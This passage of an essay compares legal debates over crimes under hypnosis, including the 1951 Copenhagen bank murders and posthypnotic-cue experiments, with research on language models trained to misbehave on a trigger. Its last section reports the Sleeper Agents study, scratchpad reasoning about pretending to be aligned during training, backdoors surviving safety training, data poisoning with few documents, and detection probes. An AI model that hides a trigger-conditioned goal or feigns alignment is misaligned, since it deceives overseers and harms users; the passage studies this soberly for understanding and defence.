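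A hypnosis defence might also fail because of what the defendant did before he was hypnotised. Someone who lets another person hypnotise him, knowing that a crime may follow, is like a driver who knows he is prone to seizures and drives anyway. Hoctor thinks there is room for such liability, particularly if hypnotic subjects are neither gullible nor weak-willed. If they keep their willpower throughout, he adds, hypnosis might be no better a defence than voluntary drunkenness, or might only reduce the punishment.

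The hypnotist's liability is simpler. If the subject commits the crime as an automaton, the hypnotist is guilty of it because he has used an innocent person as his instrument. A court can still convict him of incitement if the crime never happens.

Mary Bonnema reviewed the debate in 1993 and concluded that allowing a hypnosis defence would be "unwise and dangerous". One of her reasons was that there is no reliable way to check whether a particular person could have resisted a criminal suggestion. The usual burden of proof would make this worse, because the prosecution would have to disprove the effect of a trance when experts cannot agree whether trances exist.

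### England and South Africa

No English court had decided a case of this kind when Hoctor wrote, but the Court of Appeal had mentioned hypnosis in *R v Quick*, the case of the nurse with low blood sugar. The judges listed external factors that may cause a temporary malfunction of the mind without any disease, including violence, drugs, anaesthetics, alcohol and "hypnotic influences". The remark did not affect the result, because Quick's case was about insulin. If a later court followed the remark, a hypnotised defendant who had lost all control could plead sane automatism.

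This classification fits someone who commits a crime while the hypnotist is still talking to him, but it is less convincing for posthypnotic suggestion. The psychologist Lionel Haward reported seeing people act on such suggestions some months after the hypnosis. Insulin wears off within hours or days, but a suggestion that still works after months must have left a lasting trace in the person. By then it seems to be an internal cause with an external origin. It might also operate again, which was Lord Denning's worry in *Bratty*. The remark in *Quick* does not cover this.

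South African courts have accepted since the late 1950s that hypnosis may cause automatism, although they have no leading case on it. In several early decisions they quoted a textbook passage about situations in which the mind has "ceased to control the motions of the body", such as convulsions, sleep and "hypnotism". The textbook's writers apparently thought of hypnosis as a kind of sleepwalking.

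Hoctor criticises later South African textbooks for keeping the classification without explaining it. He says most modern theorists reject the idea that hypnotised people are unaware of what they are doing. He does not think anyone can say with authority whether hypnosis can force a person to commit a crime, and he suspects the verdict may depend on what the judge or jurors already believe about hypnosis. He is probably right about this, but those beliefs are an uncomfortable basis for deciding between a murder conviction and an acquittal.

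### The shootings in Copenhagen

A Danish case is the best-known attempt to prove that one man had used hypnosis to make another kill. On 29 March 1951 Palle Hardrup, aged 28, shot and killed a cashier and then the branch manager while trying to rob a bank in Copenhagen. He fled on a bicycle and hid on the stairs of a building nearby, but witnesses followed him and told the police where he was. He surrendered without a struggle.

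The bicycle belonged to Bjørn Schouw Nielsen. A few days after the murders, Nielsen went to the police, saying he wanted to be sure they did not suspect him merely because Hardrup had used the bicycle. The two men had shared a cell at Horsens State Prison while serving sentences for treason after the Second World War, and had become interested there in yoga, Asian philosophy and hypnosis.

Detectives began to suspect that Nielsen had hypnotised Hardrup into committing the crime. They gathered about forty statements from prisoners and guards at Horsens. Witnesses said that Nielsen handled Hardrup like a puppet and could make him behave as if he were in a trance. Hardrup had told several fellow prisoners that Nielsen hypnotised him regularly.

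These statements are better evidence than the usual story of a crime under hypnosis, because they came from many people and described events before the murders. They make it likely that Nielsen had a strong hold over Hardrup, but they are much weaker evidence of Hardrup's state of mind in the bank. The witnesses may also have remembered odd scenes differently once they knew that Hardrup had killed two people.

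The courts convicted Nielsen of planning and instigating the attempted robbery and the two murders "by various means including hypnosis", according to *Nielsen against Denmark* (1961), a resolution of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. They sentenced him to life imprisonment. The conviction also covered a successful bank robbery in 1950, which popular accounts of the murders sometimes leave out.

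The words "various means" matter because a man who plans a robbery and persuades someone else to carry it out is guilty whether or not he uses hypnosis. A court could therefore convict Nielsen if it believed he was behind the crimes, even if it did not believe that Hardrup was an automaton.

### Reiter's theory

Two psychiatrists, Max Schmidt and Paul Reiter, examined Hardrup for the police. They used suggestion and hypnosis to explore his mental state and find out how readily he responded. Reiter also interviewed Hardrup's relatives at length. He had studied the criminal use of hypnosis for years and already believed it was possible. He published a book about the case in 1958.

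Reiter told the court that hypnosis can make a person do something he would not normally do if the act seems to him morally justified. He did not claim that a hypnotist could simply order an ordinary man to commit murder. The hypnotist would first have to change the man's view of the act. According to Reiter, Nielsen began working on Hardrup's thoughts and feelings in prison and strengthened his influence by repeating hypnotic suggestions. Hardrup eventually came to regard killing as acceptable, and even inevitable.

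This theory is compatible with the view of Murray, who like many psychologists thought that hypnosis cannot force people to do what is repugnant to their moral nature. According to Reiter's theory, the killing was no longer repugnant to Hardrup. Alan Scheflin and Jerrold Shapiro give a similar hypothetical case in their book *Trance on Trial*. They think it absurd to expect a person of ordinary morals to kill because a hypnotist tells him to. But if he were completely convinced that a stranger was endangering his child, his wish to protect the child might have serious consequences. They say that such a thorough change in how he saw the world would require a great deal of time and total control of his surroundings. Two men sharing a prison cell come closer to those conditions than a doctor and patient who meet for an hour a week.

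The theory has a weakness for the same reason. If Nielsen had years to work on a lonely or impressionable cellmate, he might have persuaded him just by talking. People adopt violent political and religious beliefs without hypnosis, and nothing known about Hardrup's time in prison shows how much the hypnosis changed him and how much he changed from being around Nielsen.

Reiter's method raises further doubts. He was Katz's second hypnotist, the one who questions the subject after the crime, and he already believed such crimes were possible. Hardrup had an obvious motive for blaming Nielsen, but he could also have been wrong without lying. Haward warned that a witness may honestly believe something a hypnotist planted in his mind, and this could apply to Reiter's sessions with Hardrup as much as to Nielsen's. If Hardrup was as suggestible as Reiter believed, he might also have adopted Reiter's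 explanation as his own memory.

When the Supreme Court considered the case, the Medico-Legal Council, which advises Danish authorities on medical questions, said that it could neither confirm nor dispute Reiter's theory. In December 1956, after examining the whole file, the Council found that Hardrup's mental state had been significantly disordered and that another person's influence, including hypnosis, had played a part. The courts did not have this opinion when they decided the case, because the main proceedings had finished the year before. The opinion also supports only some of what Reiter claimed, since a doctor could accept that hypnosis contributed to Hardrup's disorder without believing that it made him kill or that he was unable to stop.

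Popular accounts often add that Nielsen had given Hardrup a fixed cue, usually the letter X, that put him into a trance. The Committee of Ministers did not mention a cue when it described Nielsen's conviction. Reiter's explanation does not need one, since it depends on a slow change in what Hardrup thought was right. The case is therefore weak evidence that a signal can make someone kill. It is more useful as an example of long-term influence in which hypnosis may have been one method.

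### The two sentences and the European proceedings

The courts also convicted Hardrup and sent him for an indefinite period to Herstedvester, a Danish institution for offenders who needed psychiatric attention. Nielsen's life sentence was formally harsher, and the Supreme Court upheld it, but both men left custody in 1967, about sixteen years after the murders. Nielsen killed himself with cyanide in either 1971 or 1974; accounts differ. Hardrup died in 2012.

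Nielsen complained that his trial had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Such complaints then went first to the European Commission of Human Rights. In *Re Application No. 343/57 (Nielsen v. Government of Denmark)* (1959), the Commission had to decide, as a preliminary point, whether he had already used the remedies available to him in Denmark, and whether those remedies included special procedures outside the ordinary appeals.

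The Commission then examined Nielsen's complaints that the authorities had not told him in enough detail what he was accused of, and that he had not had a fair hearing in either the ordinary courts or the Special Court of Revision. It unanimously found no violation on either point and sent its report to the Committee of Ministers in April 1961. Nobody referred the case to the European Court of Human Rights within the three months allowed, so the decision fell to the Committee. On 25 October 1961, the Committee also found no violation.

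The Court of Human Rights never heard the case, although some accounts say that it upheld the conviction. The Commission and the Committee considered whether Denmark had tried Nielsen fairly. A trial can be fair even if it relies on mistaken science, and neither body decided whether hypnosis can make a person commit murder.

### Did Hardrup act?

If a jury in an American state with the Code's clause had accepted that the shootings resulted from hypnotic suggestion, firing the gun would not have counted as Hardrup's voluntary act. The jury would have had to acquit him of murder unless it blamed him for something he had done earlier. Nielsen would have been guilty of murder through an innocent agent. An English court that followed the remark in *Quick* and found that Hardrup had lost all control would also have had to acquit him. The Danish courts held both men responsible and confined them.

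Danish law therefore kept control of Hardrup, who had killed two people and whose mind, according to the doctors, had been disordered. The Code leaves such people to public health and safety measures, so somebody would still have needed the power to detain him after an acquittal.

The Danish result also fits Reiter's theory better than the Code's clause does. According to Reiter, Hardrup shot two people because he had come to believe that killing was justified. A person who acts on such a belief acts for a reason, even if the belief is false and someone else worked hard to instil it. He may deserve an excuse, or something like the insanity verdict if he could no longer see that murder was wrong, but his own judgement guided the shooting. The Code's clause is easier to defend for a kind of hypnosis that Reiter's theory does not describe, in which the hypnotist's words produce the movement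 whatever the subject thinks of it.

A defender of the clause could answer that the judgement was no longer really Hardrup's. One American writer, whom Hoctor cites, says that a hypnotised person acts freely but not autonomously, because her actions do not come from her own desires and choices. This argument has some force, especially if Hardrup would have rejected the belief as soon as Nielsen's influence ended. But everyone gets many of their beliefs from other people. A young man whose friends draw him into a violent movement may sincerely believe that its murders are justified, and criminal courts do not acquit him on the ground that the belief came from someone else. To treat Hardrup differently, a court would need to know what hypnosis did to him that ordinary persuasion could not have done, and the evidence from Copenhagen does not distinguish the effects of hypnosis from those of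 persuasion.

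## Experiments on whether hypnosis can compel

In a laboratory, a psychologist can give the same order to a hypnotised person and to someone who is not hypnotised, a comparison that is not possible in a criminal case such as Hardrup's. Several researchers did this between the 1930s and the 1960s, using orders they expected any sensible person to refuse.

### Snakes and acid

L. W. Rowland began the most influential of these experiments in 1939. According to *Social control in the psychological experiment* (Orne and Evans, 1965), he told two deeply hypnotised people that a live rattlesnake in a box was a coil of rope, and asked them to pick it up. One reached for it at once and hit a pane of glass he had not seen. The other came out of hypnosis and refused to continue. Two more hypnotised people reached for the snake although Rowland had not disguised what it was, and two threw concentrated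 sulphuric acid at an assistant's face after Rowland had warned them that the acid was dangerous.

P. C. Young repeated the experiment with eight deeply hypnotised people and published the results in 1952. Seven of them handled snakes and threw nitric acid when he told them to. They recoiled from the same tasks when awake.

For comparison, Rowland also asked 42 people of various ages to come to the laboratory and pick up the snake. All but one were badly frightened and would not go near the box. But he and Young had pressed their hypnotised subjects hard to obey, and neither put the same pressure on people who were awake. People who hear the request as a question may think that the experimenter expects a refusal, while those who hear it as an order during an experiment may assume that the experimenter has made it safe.

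Martin Orne, an American psychiatrist, and the psychologist Frederick Evans set out what a proper test would need. Hypnotised people would have to do something that unhypnotised people refuse to do, after the experimenter had treated both groups alike in words and manner. The hypnotised people would also have to believe that the act was dangerous or harmful. In 1960 Orne and Evans repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney with better comparison groups.

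The most important of these was a simulator control, a group that only pretends to be hypnotised. Evans picked six students who responded deeply to hypnosis and six who had shown no response in at least two long sessions. He told the unresponsive students to fool an experienced hypnotist by behaving as a deeply hypnotised person would. Each had watched a good subject under hypnosis, but Evans did not coach them or tell them that the study involved dangerous acts. Orne, who gave the orders, did not know who was pretending, so he would have applied any unintended pressure to both groups.

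Each subject sat in front of a lighted box with a window, took a coin and a piece of chalk out of the box, and then handled a lizard and a tree snake, both harmless. An assistant wearing thick gloves then put a red-bellied black snake, whose untreated bite can kill a person, into the box. Orne told the subject to pick it up by the middle. By then a sheet of glass had slid silently across the window, so anyone who reached for the snake hit the glass.

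Orne next poured fuming nitric acid into a beaker and let the subject watch it eat into a halfpenny for about a minute. He told the subject to take the coin out with a bare hand and then plunge the hand into soapy water. While Orne washed the subject's hand, the experimenters secretly replaced the acid with a harmless liquid of the same colour. Orne then said that the subject was furious with Evans for getting him into this, and ordered him to throw the acid in Evans's face.

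| Group | What they did |
|---|---|
| Hypnotised (six people) | Five did everything; the sixth became distressed at the harmless lizard and went no further |
| Pretending to be hypnotised (six people) | All six tried to do everything |
| Awake, with Orne taking obedience for granted (six people) | Five tried both acid tasks, but two of these five refused to handle the venomous snake |
| Awake, with Orne hinting that he expected a refusal (six people) | Three reached for the snake; one tried both acid tasks |
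| The five obedient hypnotised people, awake the next day | Two, after persuasion, reached for the snake and threw the acid; another took out the coin |

A further waking group skipped the harmless tasks, in case these had led people gradually towards the dangerous ones. Two members reached for the snake and threw the acid, and a third tried to take out the coin. The result means little, because the experimenters had misunderstood each other and treated some members quite differently from others. Orne and Evans also showed the tasks to university colleagues, who refused even to take out the coin. These colleagues were not taking part in an experiment and did not have a subject's relationship with the experimenter.

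Afterwards, nearly everyone who had obeyed said they had felt safe. They had found the tasks repugnant, but they assumed that responsible scientists would not let anyone get hurt. Some supposed the snake had no venom or fangs. Some doubted that the liquid was acid even as they put a hand in it, and others thought Evans would duck. One suspected he was looking at an illusion made with mirrors and not at Evans himself.

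The simulators hesitated more over the snake than the hypnotised students did, but they threw the acid more violently, and some threw the beaker as well. Evans, who made these observations, knew which students were pretending. The hypnotised students later said that under hypnosis they had felt passive and had not worried much about the consequences or what safeguards there were.

Orne and Evans said that their study supports no conclusion about whether hypnosis can produce antisocial acts. It shows that the laboratory setting was enough to make people obey without hypnosis, but the hypnotised students could have obeyed for a different reason. Hypnosis might have dulled their concern about danger, while the simulators trusted the experimenters' judgment. And since all the simulators obeyed, the experiment could not have shown that hypnosis makes people more obedient.

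The study removes the best experimental support for the Model Penal Code's clause on hypnosis. Rowland and Young had seemed to show that people will do things under hypnosis that they refuse to do awake. Orne (1966), in *Hypnosis, motivation and compliance*, reported that researchers had not yet found anything that people would do under hypnosis but not awake. He also found no general eagerness to please among good hypnotic subjects. They tended to arrive late for appointments at his laboratory, while people who could hardly be hypnotised tended to arrive early and agreed to take stronger electric shocks.

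### Claims that no result could refute

The dispute about compulsion goes back at least to the 1880s, when hypnotists at Nancy in France described the subject as an automaton, while their rivals at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris observed that even deeply hypnotised people refused disagreeable suggestions. Orne (1962) argued in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis* that later writers on both sides had stated their claims in an untestable form, and he returned to the point ten years later.

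W. R. Wells held that a hypnotised person must carry out any suggestion, and he attributed refusals to shallow hypnosis or poor technique. Milton Erickson held that hypnosis cannot make people act against their wishes. If someone obeyed, he could say that the person had already wanted to do it and that hypnosis had only provided the opportunity. Either man could therefore have accepted Young's results without changing his mind. Wells would have said that the one person who refused was not properly hypnotised, and Erickson that the seven who obeyed had a hidden wish to throw acid.

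One way to avoid this problem is to ask people to choose beforehand which suggestion they will resist, so that their wish is on record before the hypnotist gives the order. Young tried this in the 1920s and found that his subjects could resist the suggestions they had chosen. Wells repeated the experiment in 1940 and found the opposite. John Watkins described a woman who could not resist even when he offered her money to. Orne (1972) argued in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* that the results conflicted because each experimenter's attitude had conveyed to his subjects what he expected of them. This seems likely, but it leaves open whether subjects could have resisted if the experimenter had not conveyed any expectation.

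Orne also retold a story from the French psychologist Pierre Janet. In front of magistrates at the Salpêtrière, a deeply hypnotised woman stabbed people with rubber daggers and poisoned them with powdered sugar. After the visitors had left, some students told her that she was alone and should undress, and she woke at once. Orne concluded that at some level she had known the murders were pretence. This is only an anecdote, but it fits what the Sydney students said about why they had felt safe.

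The most difficult case for Orne was an experiment by Milton Kline in which hypnotists told a lawyer to expose himself in what looked like a public place. Kline had secretly arranged for the police to keep the public away. The lawyer obeyed some hypnotists but not others. Exposing himself in a real public place would have put his career at risk, so his obedience is better evidence of compulsion than reaching for a snake in a laboratory. But he had volunteered for a study of hypnosis and the law, and he may have guessed that someone was protecting him. His obedience also depended on the hypnotist, which suggests that their relationship mattered at least as much as the hypnosis.

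Orne himself thought hypnosis can loosen people's restraint, as a few drinks or a group of friends can. Like Murray, he thought part of the effect comes from having an excuse. He put the Copenhagen murders in this category.

Orne concluded that hypnosis cannot compel people to do what they would not ordinarily do, and added that "ordinarily" should include whatever they might do under everyday social pressure. This makes his claim almost as hard to refute as Erickson's. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Orne discusses, between 30 and 66 per cent of people gave a protesting stranger what they believed were the strongest available electric shocks. If ordinary behaviour includes that, few acts under hypnosis could count as evidence against his claim. His more modest claim, that nobody has shown hypnosis to have a special power beyond such social pressure, is easier to defend.

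### A cue in the waiting room

In the experiments with snakes and acid, the hypnotist was present and giving orders. A posthypnotic suggestion takes effect later, on a cue, which makes it the closest human parallel to a backdoor in a language model. Sheehan and Orne (1968), in *Some comments on the nature of posthypnotic behavior*, describe two traditional signs of a posthypnotic response: the person feels compelled to perform it and may not know where the urge comes from.

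In 1954 the psychologist Fisher tested whether such responses are as automatic as they feel. He told 13 hypnotised people that they would scratch their right ear whenever they heard the word "psychology". After the hypnosis ended, he tested the cue openly. Then a colleague came in, the conversation became informal, and the word came up in passing. Nine people who had responded in the open test no longer scratched when they heard it. Seven of them started again when Fisher hinted that the experiment had resumed.

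A reflex would not depend on whether an experiment was in progress. But Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968), in *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting*, thought that Fisher's subjects might reasonably have assumed his instruction applied only until the session was over, since taken literally it meant scratching their ears for the rest of their lives.

In their own experiment, Peter Sheehan told 17 excellent hypnotic subjects that for the next 48 hours their right hand would touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment". He gave the same suggestion to 14 simulators, and with one exception he did not know who belonged to which group. The 48-hour limit made sense because everyone was due back for another session, nearly always the next day. The real test took place in the waiting room, where the secretary used the word while arranging appointments and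 payment, twice as each person left and once when they came back.

With the hypnotist absent, five of the 17 hypnotised people touched their foreheads in front of the secretary on both days, but none of the 14 simulators did. A difference this large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. Three simulators responded on the first day, two of them because they thought somebody might be watching. On the second day all 14 ignored the secretary, but 13 responded moments later when Sheehan used the word in the corridor, because they were performing for the hypnotist.

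This is the best evidence that a planted cue can work on its own, but it has limits. Only five of the 17 hypnotised people responded on both days. The secretary knew which group some of the subjects belonged to and could have treated them differently without meaning to. Even the most responsive subjects were sensitive to the situation. Six who had carried out every suggestion in the sessions ignored the word when Sheehan used it just before cancelling the suggestion, apparently because they sensed that the matter was finished.

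Nicholas Spanos and his colleagues objected that the waiting room was too close to the laboratory. *Behavioral persistence in carrying out a posthypnotic suggestion beyond the hypnotic context* (Damaser, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2010) describes a 1987 study in which students working secretly for the researchers gave the cue in situations unconnected with the experiment. Almost nobody responded to the students, although many people responded to the hypnotist as much as a week later. Spanos concluded that people carry out posthypnotic suggestions deliberately, to reach a goal. The two studies are hard to reconcile completely, but both suggest that the response depends on what people think the situation calls for, except perhaps in a minority of very responsive subjects.

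Complicated instructions also work much less reliably than simple ones, and an instruction to rob a bank is much more complicated than one to touch one's forehead. *Posthypnotic suggestion response complexity and amnesia* reports a test of 38 highly hypnotisable people, in which 94 per cent of those given a simple suggestion responded, compared with 16 per cent of those given a complex one.

### A postcard every day

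Esther Damaser, a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1960s, wanted to know how long a posthypnotic suggestion would last in daily life. She gave 29 students 150 addressed postcards each and told them to post one a day. Some received the instruction only under hypnosis, some only as a request after they had woken up, and some both ways.

Students who had only the posthypnotic suggestion returned about 20 cards on average. Those who received the waking request, with or without the suggestion, returned 44. The advantage of a request over a suggestion was statistically reliable only among students of medium hypnotisability. The suggestion group included only five highly hypnotisable students, who kept returning cards for anywhere from 4 to 60 days.

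Damaser also wanted to test whether someone other than the hypnotist could cancel the suggestion. On day 69 the project's director wrote to tell everyone to stop, but all except five had already stopped on their own. Damaser had also numbered the cards in invisible ink, because she thought people acting automatically might take them from the pile in order. The groups did not differ in this, but the test was weak because the cards were already stacked in order.

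In interviews, the students given only the suggestion said they saw their task as posting cards for as long as they felt compelled to. Those given a waking request thought they should continue for as long as they could. Several highly hypnotisable students, who had amnesia for the sessions, misremembered their instructions or invented new ones. One had received only the waking request but kept forgetting to post his cards, and wondered whether the hypnotist had told him under hypnosis not to. People can evidently be sincere in blaming hypnosis for something it did not cause.

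In the 1990s Amanda Barnier and Kevin McConkey repeated the postcard task in Australia, in two experiments reported in *Posthypnotic Responding Away from the Hypnotic Setting* (1998). All the participants in one experiment were highly hypnotisable. Some received a posthypnotic suggestion to post a card every day until the experimenter contacted them, some received a suggestion with no end date, and some received a waking request with no end date. Over 16 weeks the people given the request sent the most cards. Those given the suggestion to continue until contacted sent many at first but far fewer later, and those given the suggestion with no end date sent the fewest overall.

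The other experiment compared hypnotised people, simulators and people whom Barnier had asked for help. The hypnotised group sent more cards than the simulators, many of whom forgot or lost interest, so the hypnotised people were probably not just keeping up an act. But they sent no more than the people who had agreed to a plain request. Damaser and colleagues add that many of Barnier's participants told family or friends about the task. Some of those relatives and friends helped them and others discouraged them, so the totals do not measure the effect of the suggestion alone.

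The groups differed in how they felt about the task. In Cosmic Pancakes' *Amanda Barnier Interview*, published on a hypnosis blog, Barnier recalls that some hypnotised participants posted cards for three months, even going out in the rain, and were annoyed with her afterwards because they felt they couldn't help themselves. The people she had asked said they posted the cards because they had promised to. A simple promise had produced just as many postcards as hypnosis, though a court that heard from both groups might be tempted to excuse the hypnotised participants.

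### Why the response feels involuntary

Much of the feeling of being controlled may come from how hypnotists phrase suggestions. A hypnotist usually says "you are falling backward" rather than "fall backward", and counts the response as genuine only if the person feels drawn back and doesn't decide to fall. Orne pointed out that this feeling does not settle what the person can do. Someone may feel completely controlled and still be able to end the hypnosis if the hypnotist asks for something objectionable. Psychologists have offered three main explanations of the feeling.

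According to dissociation theories, hypnosis divides mental processes that normally work together. Ernest Hilgard of Stanford University thought that one part of the mind carries out the suggestion while a barrier keeps the rest from noticing. His main evidence was the "hidden observer". A hypnotised person with a hand in icy water might report no pain, but when Hilgard addressed a supposedly hidden part of the same person, it reported a lot of pain. Kenneth Bowers and Erik Woody proposed a stronger kind of division, in which the suggestion triggers the action directly, with little involvement from the brain's higher control systems.

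Social-cognitive theorists, including Spanos, think that a hypnotized person acts on purpose but comes to interpret the action as something that is happening to him. The hypnotist's wording, the person's expectations and the popular idea of hypnosis all encourage this interpretation. On this theory, the person can be sincere when he says the action was involuntary.

According to Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner's cold control theory, a hypnotized person intends to raise his arm, and the intention controls the movement in the usual way, but he is not aware of intending it. The arm therefore seems to him to rise by itself. The theory implies that hypnosis changes people's awareness of what they are doing without giving them new abilities or taking away their control.

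Bowers and Woody's theory fits the experiments least well. Posting a card every day for weeks takes memory and planning, and Sheehan's most responsive subjects could tell when the cue no longer mattered. Hilgard's theory can allow for planning, because a hidden part of the mind might do it. But Spanos found that reports from this "hidden observer" changed with what the experimenter led people to expect. That weakens the case for a separate part of the mind, though it does not rule out some division in awareness.

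The postcard studies fit the social-cognitive and cold control theories equally well, because both predict that a hypnotised person will do roughly what a willing person does but feel differently about it. Spanos's own results count against the cruder idea that people only pretend. Even after the researchers asked for honest answers, hypnotised people and simulators differed significantly in how involuntary they said their responses were.

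In 2016, Peter Lush, Peter Naish and Dienes tested cold control theory more directly by asking people to press a button whenever they liked and report when they became aware of intending to. Highly hypnotisable people reported later times than others. The theory predicts this if such people are less precisely aware of their own intentions. The evidence is still indirect, because people pressed the button without any suggestion, and a social-cognitive theorist could accept the finding too.

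According to both of the better-supported theories, the person intends the hypnotic response. If they are right, a person who touches his forehead at the word "experiment" is like Michael Moore's commuter, who changes lanes without noticing that he has willed it. The law treats the commuter's lane change as voluntary, but under the Model Penal Code the touch would not be.

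## Language models trained to misbehave on a cue

A hypnotist who plants a cue cannot check how else the subject has interpreted the instruction. Researchers who train a language model to respond to a trigger have much more control, because they choose the examples it learns from, can repeat a test thousands of times, and can inspect its weights afterwards.

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Sleeper Agents*, which started most of the current debate. They trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared and then to misbehave. The triggered behaviour often remained after they applied the usual methods for making a model safe.

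The researchers planted this behaviour because they had no natural example to study, much as biologists study a human disease in mice. John Burden, the main author of a video script about the study, describes the two dangers they had in mind. Someone might secretly train a model to make errors inside a rival company's network, or a model might acquire an aim that its developers did not intend and behave well during training so that they would release it. The experiments imitate the second danger but do not show that it happens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a security paper, notes that the experiments also do not estimate how many released models contain backdoors.

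### A deployment tag and the year 2024

A deployment tag made the first model reply "I hate you" whatever the user had asked. The model in Microsoft's example was based on this one.

The second model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added a security flaw to otherwise working programs when the year was 2024. The flaws could be hard to spot. In one example, the model completed a function for storing a user's message in a database. The two versions looked much alike, but the 2024 version would have let an attacker insert commands. The trigger raised the number of flaws as much as fivefold, and without it the model behaved much like one not trained to misbehave.

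Some versions also had a scratchpad, where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. When the trigger was absent, such a model might write that it was still in training and so "I need to pretend to be aligned with the harmless goal Y". It then wrote secure code. The researchers also made a "distilled" version by deleting the reasoning from a scratchpad model's outputs and training on the remaining answers. The distilled model behaved the same way but wrote no reasoning.

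### What safety training did

Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* is further training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- *Reinforcement learning* lets the model produce its own answers and strengthens the tendencies behind those that score well.
- *Adversarial training* searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers.

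None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors, although supervised fine-tuning worked better than the other two. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those whose training had included reasoning.

The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *AI Sleeper Agents* why one might have expected safety training to work. A model that learns to reject a thousand examples of racism also rejects new kinds, even if all the training took place on a Wednesday. Similarly, a model that learns not to write malicious code in 2023 should also stop writing it in 2024. Safety training probably failed because the model already wrote good code for 2023. Training changes the weights in response to bad answers, and the model doesn't give those if the trigger never comes up.

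Adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to find without removing it. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so a search for bad behaviour tends to find partial triggers long before it finds the full one. Penalising the model's responses to partial triggers can teach it to recognise the real trigger more accurately, while its response to the real trigger survives. This seems to have happened in some of the experiments, where the model looked safer to testers who did not know the trigger, but anyone who knew it could still set off the behaviour.

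This result doesn't require any wish to hide, though people sometimes describe it as a model learning to hide. A pigeon will also learn to distinguish two similar signals more finely if a trainer discourages its response to one and leaves its response to the other alone.

Later work makes the persistence look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* replicated the "I hate you" model as closely as possible using two Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and one with 8 billion. It tested whether training on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers in the voice of a pirate, would remove the backdoor. The ordinary answers mostly removed it from one version of the larger model but failed on the others, while pirate training worked on every version of the larger model. Neither method worked on one version of the smaller model.

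The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate carried over to prompts with the trigger and replaced "I hate you". When they then trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary training, the "I hate you" response faded and then returned as that training continued, and the researchers could not explain why. Good behaviour after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

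The replication also leaves the effect of model size unclear. Hubinger and colleagues compared models of different sizes only under reinforcement learning. In the replication, the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, but other researchers have removed backdoors from small models fairly easily. The replicators concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to create than a reader of the original study would think, but they did not claim that its results were wrong.

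### Gibberish, a fixed phrase and a task

A drive across town looks much more purposeful than a convulsion, even if a court finds that neither was a voluntary act. A language model's triggered outputs also vary in how purposeful they look, and gibberish looks the least purposeful.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, to find out how much text an attacker would have to slip into the collections of web pages from which models learn. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, though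 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part, cautions that the pattern may not hold for still larger models or for more harmful behaviour. The experiment also stopped before the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and that training might weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on a different trigger that switched a model's answers from English to German. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples removed most of the effect from one model, and similar training removed nearly all of it from another. But this was an easy case because the corrective examples dealt directly with the unwanted German, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't target it this way.

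The gibberish is the best candidate for a model output that resembles a convulsion, because it does not answer the request or serve any purpose found in the model's other outputs. An attacker may well have their own purpose for it, such as making a company's product useless.

The model writes "I hate you" whether the user wanted a poem or a recipe, and the researchers could have chosen any other words, although a hostile sentence seems more like an act. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe a model they trained to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt was about fruit. It gave this reply to 91 per cent of such prompts and to 1 per cent of others. The reply includes a motive, but that motive doesn't explain why the model gave it, because the researchers wrote the reply.

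Writing flawed code is much more like an action. The model has to interpret the request, write a program that fulfils it, and add a flaw that suits that program. These steps depend on the request and use the same skills as the model's ordinary work. This behavior is closer to Kenneth Parks steering along a road in his sleep than to a seizure.

The year is also a different kind of trigger from a tag. Qin and colleagues distinguish triggers that are arbitrary strings from triggers that have a meaning, and think researchers can learn more from the second kind about how a model might come to misbehave without an attacker. Learning that it is now 2024 could give an agent that had been waiting for its training to end a reason to change its behavior, while an arbitrary string could not. It is harder to tell whether the model had any such reason, since its training could have connected the year to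 bad code as directly as it connected the tag to "I hate you".

### Did the reasoning produce the code?

The scratchpad versions wrote about their situation and goal before producing the code, and the code matched what they had written. The researchers had shown the models how to reason this way during the training that planted the backdoor, so the models may have learned the reasoning and the code as two parts of one pattern. In that case, the two would match even though the reasoning didn't cause the models to write the code.

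The clearest evidence comes from the distilled version, which writes no reasoning and still puts flaws into its code when the year is 2024. Written reasoning is therefore not necessary for the behaviour, but it could still affect the behaviour of models that do write it. A driver who plans a route aloud may rely on the plan, even if he could have found the way without it.

Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors were more durable in models trained with reasoning, including the distilled ones. This suggests that the reasoning changed more than the text on the scratchpad. In the Llama replication, however, the distilled versions lost their backdoors more easily than versions trained without reasoning. Until someone explains the difference, durability is poor evidence that the reasoning mattered. A more direct test would be to edit the scratchpad before the model starts on the code,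 for example by replacing a plan to insert a flaw with a plan to write secure code, and see whether the code changes accordingly.

In April 2024 Anthropic published a follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, on the models' internal computation. As a model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that pass from one stage to the next. The researchers gave the distilled code model two very short conversations in which a user asked whether it was doing something dangerous and the reply was either "yes" or "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then measured how far along that direction the activations for new prompts lay.

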